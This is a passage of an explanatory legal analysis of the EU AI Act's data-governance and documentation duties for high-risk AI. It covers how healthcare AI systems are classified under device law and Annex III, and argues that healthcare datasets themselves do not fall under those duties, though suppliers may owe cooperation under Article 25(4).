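# The EU AI Act Proposal's Documentation and Data-Governance Duties for High-Risk AI, and Whether Healthcare Datasets Fall Under Them

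## What did the Commission propose in 2021, and what is the law now?

The EU AI Act is a European Union law on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a revised version in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. They amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The part on data and documentation kept its structure through both revisions. Whoever makes a "high-risk" AI system must govern the data used to develop it, keep a technical file, build in logging and human oversight, and declare how accurate the system is. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. For AI in medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

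An EU regulation binds people and companies directly in every member state. The European Commission chose that form, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied its proposal, so that the definition of AI, the prohibitions and the classification would be the same across the EU. *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, contrasts this with the non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued. The proposal's articles appear in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that prints Italy's comments beside the Commission's wording. From the start, the articles gave a company in Boston or Seoul that sells an AI system into the EU the same duties as one in Lyon.

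### The tiers of risk

The Commission wanted a company's obligations to depend on how dangerous its system's intended use is. Its memorandum listed three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The European Commission's current *AI Act* page lists four, because it gives a separate level to systems that only have to disclose what they are.

Prohibited practices are at the top. The proposal listed four: subliminal manipulation that causes harm, exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. The Commission now counts nine. The newest prohibition covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and took effect on 2 December 2026.

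High-risk AI systems are legal only if they meet a set of requirements and pass a check before sale. A system can qualify as high-risk through product law if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU safety law listed in an annex, and the product also needs a third-party assessment. A system can also qualify through its use, if that use is listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Medical AI qualifies mainly through product law, because the annex of safety laws includes the EU's two medical device regulations.

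Below the high-risk tier, some systems only have to meet transparency requirements. A chatbot's maker must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. For everything else, the Commission proposed no new obligations, only voluntary codes of conduct under which makers of low-risk systems could follow the high-risk requirements.

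The system's intended purpose usually decides its tier. This is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical file. The European Commission took the idea from product safety law and said that classification depends on a system's specific purpose and manner of use as well as what it does. Because sales material counts, a provider cannot rely on cautious instructions if its brochure promises more.

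The example classifier is a hypothetical AI system that reads chest X-rays and marks those with signs of lung disease. Its maker trained it on a public research dataset and one hospital's image archive, and plans to sell it under its own name to hospitals in the EU as an aid to diagnosis. If the company offered the same software only for cataloguing old images in a research archive, the intended purpose would be different and the legal classification could be too, even with the same training data.

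### Who carries the duties, and which data they concern

The proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with one of several listed techniques and generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Italy objected that this definition might miss AI that runs purely in hardware, on specialised chips. The enacted definition, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's official online text, avoids this gap because it covers a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

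Most duties fall on the provider, which is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This applies even if the system is free. The Act defines providers slightly more narrowly than the 2021 proposal did. Under the proposal, it was enough to develop a system "with a view to" marketing it or putting it into service, but the Act requires the provider to actually do one of these. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a hospital that builds a classifier and runs it on its own wards under its own name can be a provider.

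A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The proposal called this party the "user", which could be confused with the person operating the system. In the classifier example, the company is the provider and each hospital that buys the system is a deployer. A hospital does not become either one merely by supplying training images.

Three kinds of data matter, and the law separates them by their job in development:

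- **Training data** fit the system's learnable parameters. In the example classifier these are the X-rays from which the neural network learns its weights.
- **Validation data** serve to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that it does not learn by itself, for instance when to stop training so that the network does not simply memorise its examples. They may be a separate set or a portion of the training set.
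- **Testing data** give an independent evaluation of the system before release, to confirm that it performs as expected.

The Act's use of "validation" may confuse medical readers. In clinical research, "external validation" usually means a check on patients from somewhere else, which is much closer to what the Act calls testing.

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements. A notified body is an independent organisation that national authorities have designated to carry out these assessments. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written to support EU law. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, a system whose provider follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

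The amount of outside scrutiny a system gets depends on why it counts as high-risk. For most of the uses in Annex III, the Commission proposed that providers assess their own systems, because the field was new and few people yet knew how to audit it. It made an exception for remote biometric identification. For products such as medical devices, it proposed adding the AI requirements to the assessment the product already undergoes.

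### The seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 hold the substance. The Act kept the proposal's numbering, though not all of its wording. In the version of 2021, which the Council of the European Union circulated, they come to this:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them and tests the system, and keeps doing so over the system's life.
- **Article 10, data governance:** the provider manages the training, validation and testing data and examines them for bias and gaps.
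- **Article 11, technical file:** the provider documents, before release, how the system meets the requirements, and keeps the file up to date.
- **Article 12, logging:** the provider designs the system to record events automatically while it runs.
- **Article 13, information for users:** the provider supplies clear instructions on the system's purpose, performance and limits.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the provider makes it possible for people to monitor the system, override its output and stop it.
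- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the provider achieves an appropriate level of each and declares the accuracy in the instructions.

Risk management connects the other duties. Suppose the archive behind the example classifier comes from a hospital that treats few children. Under Article 9, the company should recognize that the system may miss disease in young patients, and under Article 10 it should find the corresponding gap in its data. It then has to address the problem, for example by collecting more images of children or restricting the intended purpose to adults. It tests the resulting system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, records the work in the technical file, and tells hospitals how well the system performs on the groups it is meant for. The radiologist must remain able to disregard a wrong output. Once the system is in use, the logs help the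 company detect problems that the tests missed.

The proposal allowed some risk to remain after these measures. The provider had to judge that risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and inform the user of it. The proposal also called for "an appropriate level of accuracy" without setting a number, so both requirements left a good deal to judgment.

The Commission left these gaps on purpose. It regarded the requirements as a minimum that many careful companies already met, and had derived them from ethics guidelines that more than 350 organisations had tried out. It expected harmonised standards or other technical specifications to supply the detail, and otherwise left the solution to the provider's engineering judgment. This gives providers flexibility, but a company that wants to know in advance whether its dataset is good enough will look to the standards first.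 The delay to the standards also delayed the timetable.

### From proposal to present law

The Commission's proposal is dated 21 April 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and both institutions approved the text in the spring of 2024. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

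The AI Act entered into force before its duties began to apply, and different parts of it apply from different dates. Under the original plan described by the law firm Cooley, the rules for high-risk AI systems would apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

By late 2025 neither the standards nor many of the national authorities were ready, and on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, subject to final deadlines. The Council and Parliament both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

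Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Council followed on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change of date to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The legislators thought these delays would have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the old date.

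The main dates of application are now these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; measures on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems, with a short extension for some older ones |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
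| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Nobody can therefore be in breach of Articles 9 to 15 today. If the example classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device, its provider has until August 2028 to comply, but the medical device regulations and EU privacy law already apply to it. The European Union brought forward one data provision of the Act so that providers could prepare. It already allows them, under strict conditions, to process special-category data, such as health data or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias.

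The duties may still change before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit them for products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection.

Under Article 111(2) as amended, the high-risk duties will apply to systems placed on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. The test concerns the type and model, so one lawful sale before that date is enough to protect later copies. If the company sold the first copy of its example classifier in July 2028 and left the design alone, it could keep selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Retraining the network on a second hospital's images is a harder case, because the company would have to decide whether that changes the design significantly.

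Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This requirement is part of the rule on systems already on the market, so it reads more naturally as an end to their exemption than as extra time for new systems, although Cooley presents it as a general extension for the public sector. The example classifier's obligations would then depend largely on whether a state-run hospital counts as a public authority.

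## Which healthcare AI systems count as high-risk?

Under both the proposal and the Act, a healthcare AI system is high-risk only if it qualifies through one of the two routes in Article 6, which are product law and the specific uses listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, but health is not one of them, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in healthcare. Diagnostic software usually qualifies through product law, but much of the software hospitals use for tasks such as scheduling and billing does not qualify by either route.

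The most detailed official reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May with worked examples for both routes. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how national authorities are likely to classify a system. The Commission wrote the draft before the 2026 amendment became law, and the consultation closed on 23 July. The Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

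### The product route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires third-party assessment of the product. The proposal had the same test but listed the laws in its Annex II. In *Interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act for the Health Sector*, written for the non-profit Health Action International, van Oirschot and Ooms (2022) found only two laws in that annex relevant to health: the regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

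A provider therefore has to determine first whether its software is a medical device. It is one if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, regardless of where it is used. The preamble to the medical device regulation excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

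The next question is the device's risk class. Medical devices fall into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest risk to highest. Manufacturers of most Class I devices certify their own products, while a notified body takes part from Class IIa upwards. For software, Rule 11 of the medical device regulation sets the class:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa.
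- It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

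A separate rule puts contraceptive software in Class IIb. The Commission has proposed changing Rule 11, and the change could affect which systems count as high-risk even if the AI Act itself stays the same.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025) shows which device classes meet the conditions of Article 6(1). The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. In vitro diagnostics have their own classes, from A to D.

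| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device, ordinary Class I | No | No |
| Medical device, Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Medical device, Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Product without a medical purpose that device law also covers (Annex XVI) | Yes | Yes |
| In vitro diagnostic, Class A, non-sterile | No | No |
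| In vitro diagnostic, Class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| In vitro diagnostic, Class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

The Medical Device Coordination Group explains that a device's class determines whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not raise the device's class. The two laws also treat risk differently, so a Class IIa device, which is lower-middle risk under device law, is still high-risk under the AI Act.

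Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's commentary, takes the stricter view that a manufacturer of Class I software cannot use self-certification to stay out of the high-risk tier. It relies on the Commission's treatment of products such as toys, whose manufacturers can sometimes avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. The Commission still regards such a product as high-risk, because the law requires extra scrutiny of it in one form or another. But the device regulations contain no such option, as Osborne Clarke notes, and ordinary Class I software never needed a notified body, so the coordination group's table is the better guide on this point.

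The last row of the table covers hospitals that build their own tools. A hospital that developed a tool like the example classifier for its own wards, within device law's limits for in-house devices, could be a provider without having a high-risk system under Article 6(1). It would still have to check whether Annex III covers the system.

Medical AI that is only part of a device has to be a safety component to qualify. Under the European Commission's reading, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce harm, or one with another purpose whose failure would endanger people or property. Financial loss alone is not enough. One of the Commission's examples is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Its medical example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. By the same reasoning, AI that manages a ventilator's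 power supply would count if a fault could stop the machine, but AI that predicts when the hospital will need to order more filters probably would not.

### The uses listed in Annex III

Van Oirschot and Ooms found only one entry relevant to health in Annex III of the 2021 proposal, point 5(c), which covers AI that dispatches emergency services such as firefighters and medical aid or sets priorities for dispatching them.

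That count is right for entries that name a medical service, but it leaves out point 5(a) of the same list. Point 5(a) covered AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for "public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It did not mention healthcare, but a public health service's software for deciding who receives long-term care could have fallen under it. The Act's wording supports this reading because it refers to essential public assistance benefits and services, "including healthcare services", which suggests that healthcare belongs to the existing category. Health Action International therefore somewhat understated the proposal's reach. Its broader point holds, because point 5(a) covers access to care but not the quality of that care.

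The Act has more entries that matter for health:

- point 1(b), sorting people by sensitive characteristics, including health, that the AI infers from biometric data;
- point 1(c), recognising emotions from biometric data;
- point 5(a), deciding eligibility for essential public services, now with healthcare named;
- point 5(c), assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
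- point 5(d), evaluating emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

Triage means deciding which patients need attention first. The Act's wording is awkward because, read literally, it covers AI that dispatches "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", although dispatching a triage system makes no sense. The European Commission's examples are more sensible. AI that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it performs no clinical assessment, and so is a chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. AI that schedules appointments, estimates healing times for bed planning or transcribes emergency calls without classifying them falls outside point 5(d).

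Many triage tools are also medical devices, and it is unclear whether these fall under both routes. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both at once. The Commission's wording gives that view some support by calling such devices "also" high-risk under Article 6(1). But the next sentence applies Annex III to systems that Article 6(1) does not cover, which makes Annex III look like a fallback. Such a tool is high-risk on either reading, but the start date could differ, because the duties begin eight months earlier for Annex III systems than for products. On both readings, Annex III also covers Class I triage tools, which the product route does not.

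Point 1(b) could cover far more medical AI than the triage entry. The European Commission gives the example of a system that records how patients walk, infers their state of health and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. It considers this biometric categorisation, and therefore high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke, biometric data under the draft also includes heartbeats, eye movements and the electrical signals of the heart and brain. Tools that use such signals to track Parkinson's disease or detect dementia could then fall under Annex III.

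If the final guidelines keep this approach, much diagnostic software may fall under both routes. The reasoning might extend to the example classifier, since a chest X-ray also records physical characteristics from which the system infers disease. That would go well beyond an example about walking, but the provider has reason to watch for the final text because it might have to comply in December 2027 instead of August 2028.

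Emotion recognition matters mainly for consumer products. The European Commission considers a smartwatch high-risk if it infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate, even when only the wearer sees the result. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a system that detects only those does not count as emotion recognition.

Whether point 5(a) covers a system for eligibility decisions depends on who uses it. The Act does not define a public authority, and the Commission borrows a definition from the EU's Court of Justice. The definition includes bodies that the state set up under public law and that only the state can dissolve, as well as bodies that perform public services and hold special powers that private parties lack. Many state-run hospitals would probably meet the first test. A private clinic would usually meet neither, but point 5(a) could still apply if an authority delegated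 eligibility decisions to it. The Commission offers this definition for point 5(a), but it may also help decide which hospitals count as public authorities for the 2030 deadline.

In the Commission's examples under point 5(a), an AI system's classification depends on whether it influences access to care. A local authority's system for allocating limited hours of home care is high-risk. So is a system that checks whether women are eligible for a mammogram before inviting them. A system that only identifies people who may need preventive care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses its output to rank or exclude them.

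The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if an insurer uses it to predict a group's medical costs and set the premium, but not if the insurer uses it to check claims after treatment. A company that sells a health-risk predictor to hospitals may also have to consider how insurers might use it, because Osborne Clarke reads the draft as including foreseeable uses in the intended purpose unless the provider clearly excludes them in its documents, advertising and terms of service.

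### The exemption for minor tasks

Under the proposal, every system on the Annex III list was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
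- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The provider makes this judgement itself, and the European Commission wants it to read the conditions narrowly. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The system falls under point 5(a) but can be exempt, because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports. A chatbot that gives the official legal answers about a particular applicant cannot be exempt, because its answers influence the decision. Adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself to make a system exempt. Splitting the system into modules does not make it exempt either if their joint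 output influences a decision, because the Commission then assesses the modules together.

For health tools, the exception for profiling probably matters most. A listed system that profiles people is high-risk whatever its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. A triage tool that scores individual patients would therefore be very hard to exempt, even if a nurse makes the final decision.

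The exemption does not apply to the product route, so the company behind the example classifier could not avoid high-risk classification by arguing that its system only prepares images for a radiologist.

### Five systems classified

Of the five systems below, only the example classifier is high-risk in its ordinary form. Two others could become high-risk with a fairly small change in purpose.

The example classifier's provider sells it as an aid to diagnosis, so it is a medical device. Under Rule 11 it is in at least Class IIa, and Class IIb or III is plausible because a radiologist who relies on it might miss a serious disease. The provider needs to settle the class for its device assessment, but all three classes involve a notified body and make the system high-risk under the AI Act.

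Van Oirschot and Ooms conclude that an app that gives exercise or dietary advice based on age and weight is a lifestyle product, not a medical device. Annex III does not cover it either. If the company added a feature that infers the user's mood from heart rate, the app would fall under point 1(c) of Annex III. If the company advertised the app as detecting heart disease, the app would probably become a medical device in Class IIa or higher.

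A no-show predictor estimates which patients will miss a CT appointment. It has no medical purpose, so van Oirschot and Ooms place it outside device law, and the Commission leaves appointment scheduling out of the triage entry. Using it to send reminders is clearly not high-risk. The classification is less certain if a public hospital uses it to give likely absentees later appointments. The Commission already counts some forms of prioritisation as decisions about access to services, although its examples concern benefits, housing and home care.

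An AI system that streamlines hospital billing has no medical purpose, and the European Commission lists billing controls among non-safety functions. Point 5(c) does not cover checking health insurance claims, and point 5(a) does not cover assessing companies' claims for reimbursement. However, the Commission considers an AI system high-risk if a public authority uses it to flag individuals' applications for sickness benefits as possible fraud, because a flag can delay or block their benefits.

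A drug-discovery model that predicts how a molecule will behave is not high-risk, even though it may influence which medicines reach patients. It does not diagnose or treat a patient, so it is not a medical device, and Annex III has no entry for pharmaceutical research. The Act also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research.

### Do harmful systems escape?

Writing for Health Action International in 2022, van Oirschot and Ooms objected that this approach divides health AI arbitrarily, because the danger depends less on a system's declared purpose than on where and how people use it. Their example is an app that calculates fertile days from body temperature and menstrual dates. The app is in Class I and not high-risk if the provider sells it to help people conceive, but in Class IIb and high-risk if the provider sells it as contraception. A woman who uses the conception app to avoid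 pregnancy therefore faces the same risk as a user of the contraceptive app, without the assessment meant to control it.

They were also concerned about software that affects many patients without being a medical device. They wanted basic requirements and outside audits for all AI in the health sector, and a new "Healthcare" area in Annex III. Systems for planning staff and capacity can change who receives care across a whole hospital or region, and AI in drug development can leave out groups missing from the research data. Health data have long-standing biases, and the makers of systems below the high-risk tier would have no duty to look for them.

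The argument for the present approach is that classification should follow the product's risk. The European Commission explains that Article 6(1) should cover only AI that affects the safety of products already under EU law, and should spare low-risk products unnecessary burdens. The AI Act builds on the classification in device law instead of reassessing a product's risk. Specialist regulators have already sorted medical devices by the harm they can do, and manufacturers do not face a second risk scale that may contradict the first. If every AI system in a hospital were high-risk, the maker of a scheduling tool would need the same technical file as the maker of a cancer detector.

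This reply is fairly convincing for software that falls into Class I under device law. It also explains the fertility app, since people are meant to rely on the two versions for different things, and an unwanted pregnancy is more serious than a missed chance to conceive. It works less well for systems that are not products in the relevant sense. Device law was never designed to assess a regional capacity planner and has no risk class for one, so there is no product risk for the AI Act to follow. The harm may also be unfair treatment, which a safety classification can easily miss.

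The Act partly answered the objection by adding emergency triage and health insurance and by naming healthcare in the eligibility entry. The Commission's draft may make more healthcare AI high-risk if, as Osborne Clarke believes, it counts foreseeable uses as part of a system's intended purpose. Capacity planning, most wellness apps and drug discovery remain outside the high-risk category. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so a general healthcare category would need new legislation.

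## Does a healthcare dataset itself fall under the duties?

A healthcare dataset does not itself fall under the duties in Articles 9 to 15 of either the proposal or the Act, and nobody takes on those duties merely by owning or publishing one. The duties bind the provider of a high-risk AI system. They concern a dataset only if the provider uses it to train, validate or test that system, and markets the system or puts it into service. A university can store a million chest X-rays for years without having any duties under the Act, though privacy law applies to the collection from the start.

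### What the duties attach to

The definition of an AI system excludes datasets. In both the proposal and the Act, a system must generate outputs such as predictions, which a folder of scans with a table of diagnoses does not do. The proposal's article on scope, in the text that the Council of the European Union circulated, applied the law to providers and users of AI systems. The Act's longer list includes importers, distributors and product manufacturers, but it has no entry for people who collect, curate or sell data.

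The best textual support for the opposite view comes from Article 10. In the official online text, the European Commission's *Article 10*, two paragraphs have data sets as their grammatical subject. Training, validation and testing data sets "shall be subject to" governance practices, and they "shall be relevant" and sufficiently representative. Someone who read only those paragraphs could conclude that a dataset must meet the standard wherever it is.

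The rest of Article 10 rules out applying the duties to a dataset by itself. Its first paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to be developed on data that meet the criteria, so the obligation arises only in connection with a system. Data also become training data only when someone uses them for training, so the same X-ray can be covered by the article at one company and not at another. The criteria depend on the system's intended purpose, which a dataset does not have. An archive without children's scans may suit a tool for adults, for example, but its compliance can't be judged until the tool is known. Article 10 also lets a provider meet the criteria through a combination of datasets, which would make little sense if each dataset had to comply by itself.

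Article 16 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance. According to the proposal's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, one specific person should take responsibility for putting a high-risk system on the market, whether or not that person designed it. The company behind the example classifier therefore could not defend itself by showing that a university had labelled the public images badly.

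The Act's permission to process sensitive data for finding bias follows the same logic. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, pointed out that under the proposal only providers of high-risk systems could use this permission. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, according to its preamble. A registry that only curates data is still not covered, so it needs another legal basis to check its records for ethnic bias.

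### Why "healthcare is high-risk" does not settle it

A common argument is that healthcare datasets must be well governed and documented because healthcare is a high-risk area and high-risk AI needs well-governed and documented data.

Papers usually make parts of this argument. *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023), a guide for people who label text for machine learning, lists healthcare with employment and credit as areas where high-risk applications occur, then mentions the requirement that datasets be free of errors. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) interprets the proposal as making most medical applications high-risk, and *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) makes a similar claim about most healthcare AI systems under the Act. All three discuss applications or systems, but a reader who has only a dataset could easily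 conclude that the duties apply to the dataset itself.

Siddik and Pandit (2025), in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, come closer to taking it. They propose a structured form for documenting health datasets, and they describe the GDPR (the EU's privacy law) and the AI Act together as laws under which "certain data and technologies" count as high-risk because of their sensitivity and potential risks.

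Not all healthcare AI is high-risk, because a system's classification depends on device law or on a listed use. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) lists as high-risk emergency triage and medical devices that need third-party assessment. Even if every hospital AI system were high-risk, the data behind them would not be, because a dataset is not an AI system. Requiring providers to use sound data also does not make a dataset's curator a provider.

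Siddik and Pandit's sentence conflates the GDPR with the AI Act. The GDPR classifies data by type and gives health data extra protection as special-category data, whereas the AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. Siddik and Pandit themselves later describe the Act as setting risk levels for the use of AI.

The confusion matters in practice because their form includes a field for a dataset's legal risk level. A curator can fill that in for privacy law, but there is no correct entry for the AI Act, because the same X-rays could be used in the example classifier, which is high-risk, and in software that catalogues old images, which probably is not. The form's fields for intended uses and restrictions would be more informative for a provider.

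*VIDS* (2026), a standard for organising medical imaging datasets, correctly ties Article 10 to high-risk systems and presents its validation report as evidence that a company can attach to a regulatory submission, not as certification of compliance. A dataset's publisher could not certify compliance, since it depends on a system that the publisher may never see.

### What suppliers of data owe

The provider has the duties but often lacks the facts it needs to fulfil them. Under Article 10, it must address where the data came from, why they were first collected and how they were labelled, but usually only the source of the data knows these details.

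For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts who create or use health datasets, and many of them complained of missing or scattered information. One said that the hardest thing to find out is often how the labels were produced, naming chest X-rays in particular. Another had to go back and forth with data providers to learn whether "sex" in a record meant sex at birth or how the patient identified.

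The proposal addressed this problem only in Recital 60, which said, in EU Monitor's copy, that third parties involved in selling or supplying software, tools, components, pre-trained models "and data" should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers, users and the authorities. Recitals explain a law but do not create obligations, and no article of the proposal made this cooperation mandatory, so a hospital that sold its archive could have refused to explain its labels without breaking any rule in the proposal.

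The Act made cooperation binding. Article 25(4) (European Commission, *Article 25*) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This rule is stronger than the recital, but its list of what third parties supply no longer mentions data.

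#### Is a dataset a "component"?

The drafting history gives some reason to think that a healthcare dataset does not itself fall under the duties. Recital 60 listed data separately from components, which suggests that the Commission did not regard data as a component in 2021. When the legislators added AI models to the list in 2026, they could have added data too. A trained classifier also does not contain the X-rays it was trained on in the way that a car contains its brakes.

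The case for including data is stronger, though. Article 25(4) covers things that a provider uses in a system as well as things it integrates. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*) refers to components and processes that providers incorporate for purposes such as training, retraining and testing a model, and data are the most obvious thing to supply for those purposes. Recital 103, on open-source releases, describes AI components as covering software and data. The purpose of the rule also supports including data, because a provider can hardly comply with Article 10 if its data supplier will not answer questions. A company that labels scans to order also supplies a service, whether or not the scans themselves are covered.

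The provision's wording still allows a hospital to argue that it supplies raw material rather than a component. It would be safer for the company behind the example classifier to settle the matter in its contract for the archive.

#### The exception for open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are releasing a general-purpose AI model. If a dataset is a component, one released to the public under such a licence falls under this exception, and its publisher does not need an agreement with the provider. Recital 89 only encourages these publishers to supply documentation such as data sheets.

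Many public medical datasets are not open in this sense. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a collection from more than 220,000 imaging studies at one hospital. Researchers can use it free of charge, but only after signing an agreement that forbids them to share it. Recital 102 describes a free and open-source licence as one that lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the material, so the exception would probably not cover a dataset offered on these terms.

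Oddly, a publisher that restricts access to its scans to protect patients may have to negotiate an agreement with a company that builds on its data, while one that puts poorly documented scans online for anyone to copy has no duty to help. But the Act does not list suppliers among those it applies to, so it is doubtful whether an EU authority could enforce this against a hospital in Boston, for example.

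#### How far the duty should go

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, treats data as one of the inputs that Article 25(4) covers and proposes limits on the duty. The paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave the series support or input. Schnurr would apply the duty only to a supplier that has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, because otherwise rules for high-risk systems would spread to suppliers that do not know where their product ends up. A supplier could also avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk use in its terms, unless its conduct showed that it knew of and accepted such use.

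Within those limits, Schnurr suggests that a supplier of data should tell the provider:

- what type of data it supplies and what they broadly contain;
- which quality checks and bias corrections it has carried out;
- how it governed the data at each stage, from collection onwards;
- any quality metrics, records of composition, known gaps and bias results that it already has.

The supplier would answer only requests for information that the provider needs to meet a specific duty under the Act. It could publish general facts, share sensitive ones under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most sensitive, such as details of how it sourced the data, to an authority or a trusted third party. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for disclosure to an authority or third party. The supplier would also have to report relevant changes without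 being asked. For example, the hospital that supplied the example classifier's data would have to tell the company if it discovered that one scanner had mislabelled its images for a year, because the company would probably never think to ask.

Article 25(4) itself does not contain the limit to direct contracts. The limit is sensible for a hospital whose scans reach a company through a data broker, because the broker would deal with the company and get the facts from the hospital under a separate contract. But the limit would leave a company that downloaded a public dataset with nobody to ask about it.

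One could argue that the law should bind curators directly, because a popular dataset may be used in dozens of products, and every company then has to investigate the same labels. One of the experts whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed expected good documentation to spare data teams from answering the same questions repeatedly. But curators get little credit for this work, as several interviewees acknowledged, and a legal duty might persuade hospitals to stop publishing data. It would also make no sense to require a dataset to be representative before anyone knows which population it should represent.

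That last reply is convincing for quality criteria, which depend on a purpose. It does not apply to facts such as which hospitals took the scans and who labelled them, because those are the same for every user. The legislators could have required anyone who publishes health data for AI to disclose these facts, but they relied on contracts and encouragement instead.

### When research data enter a product

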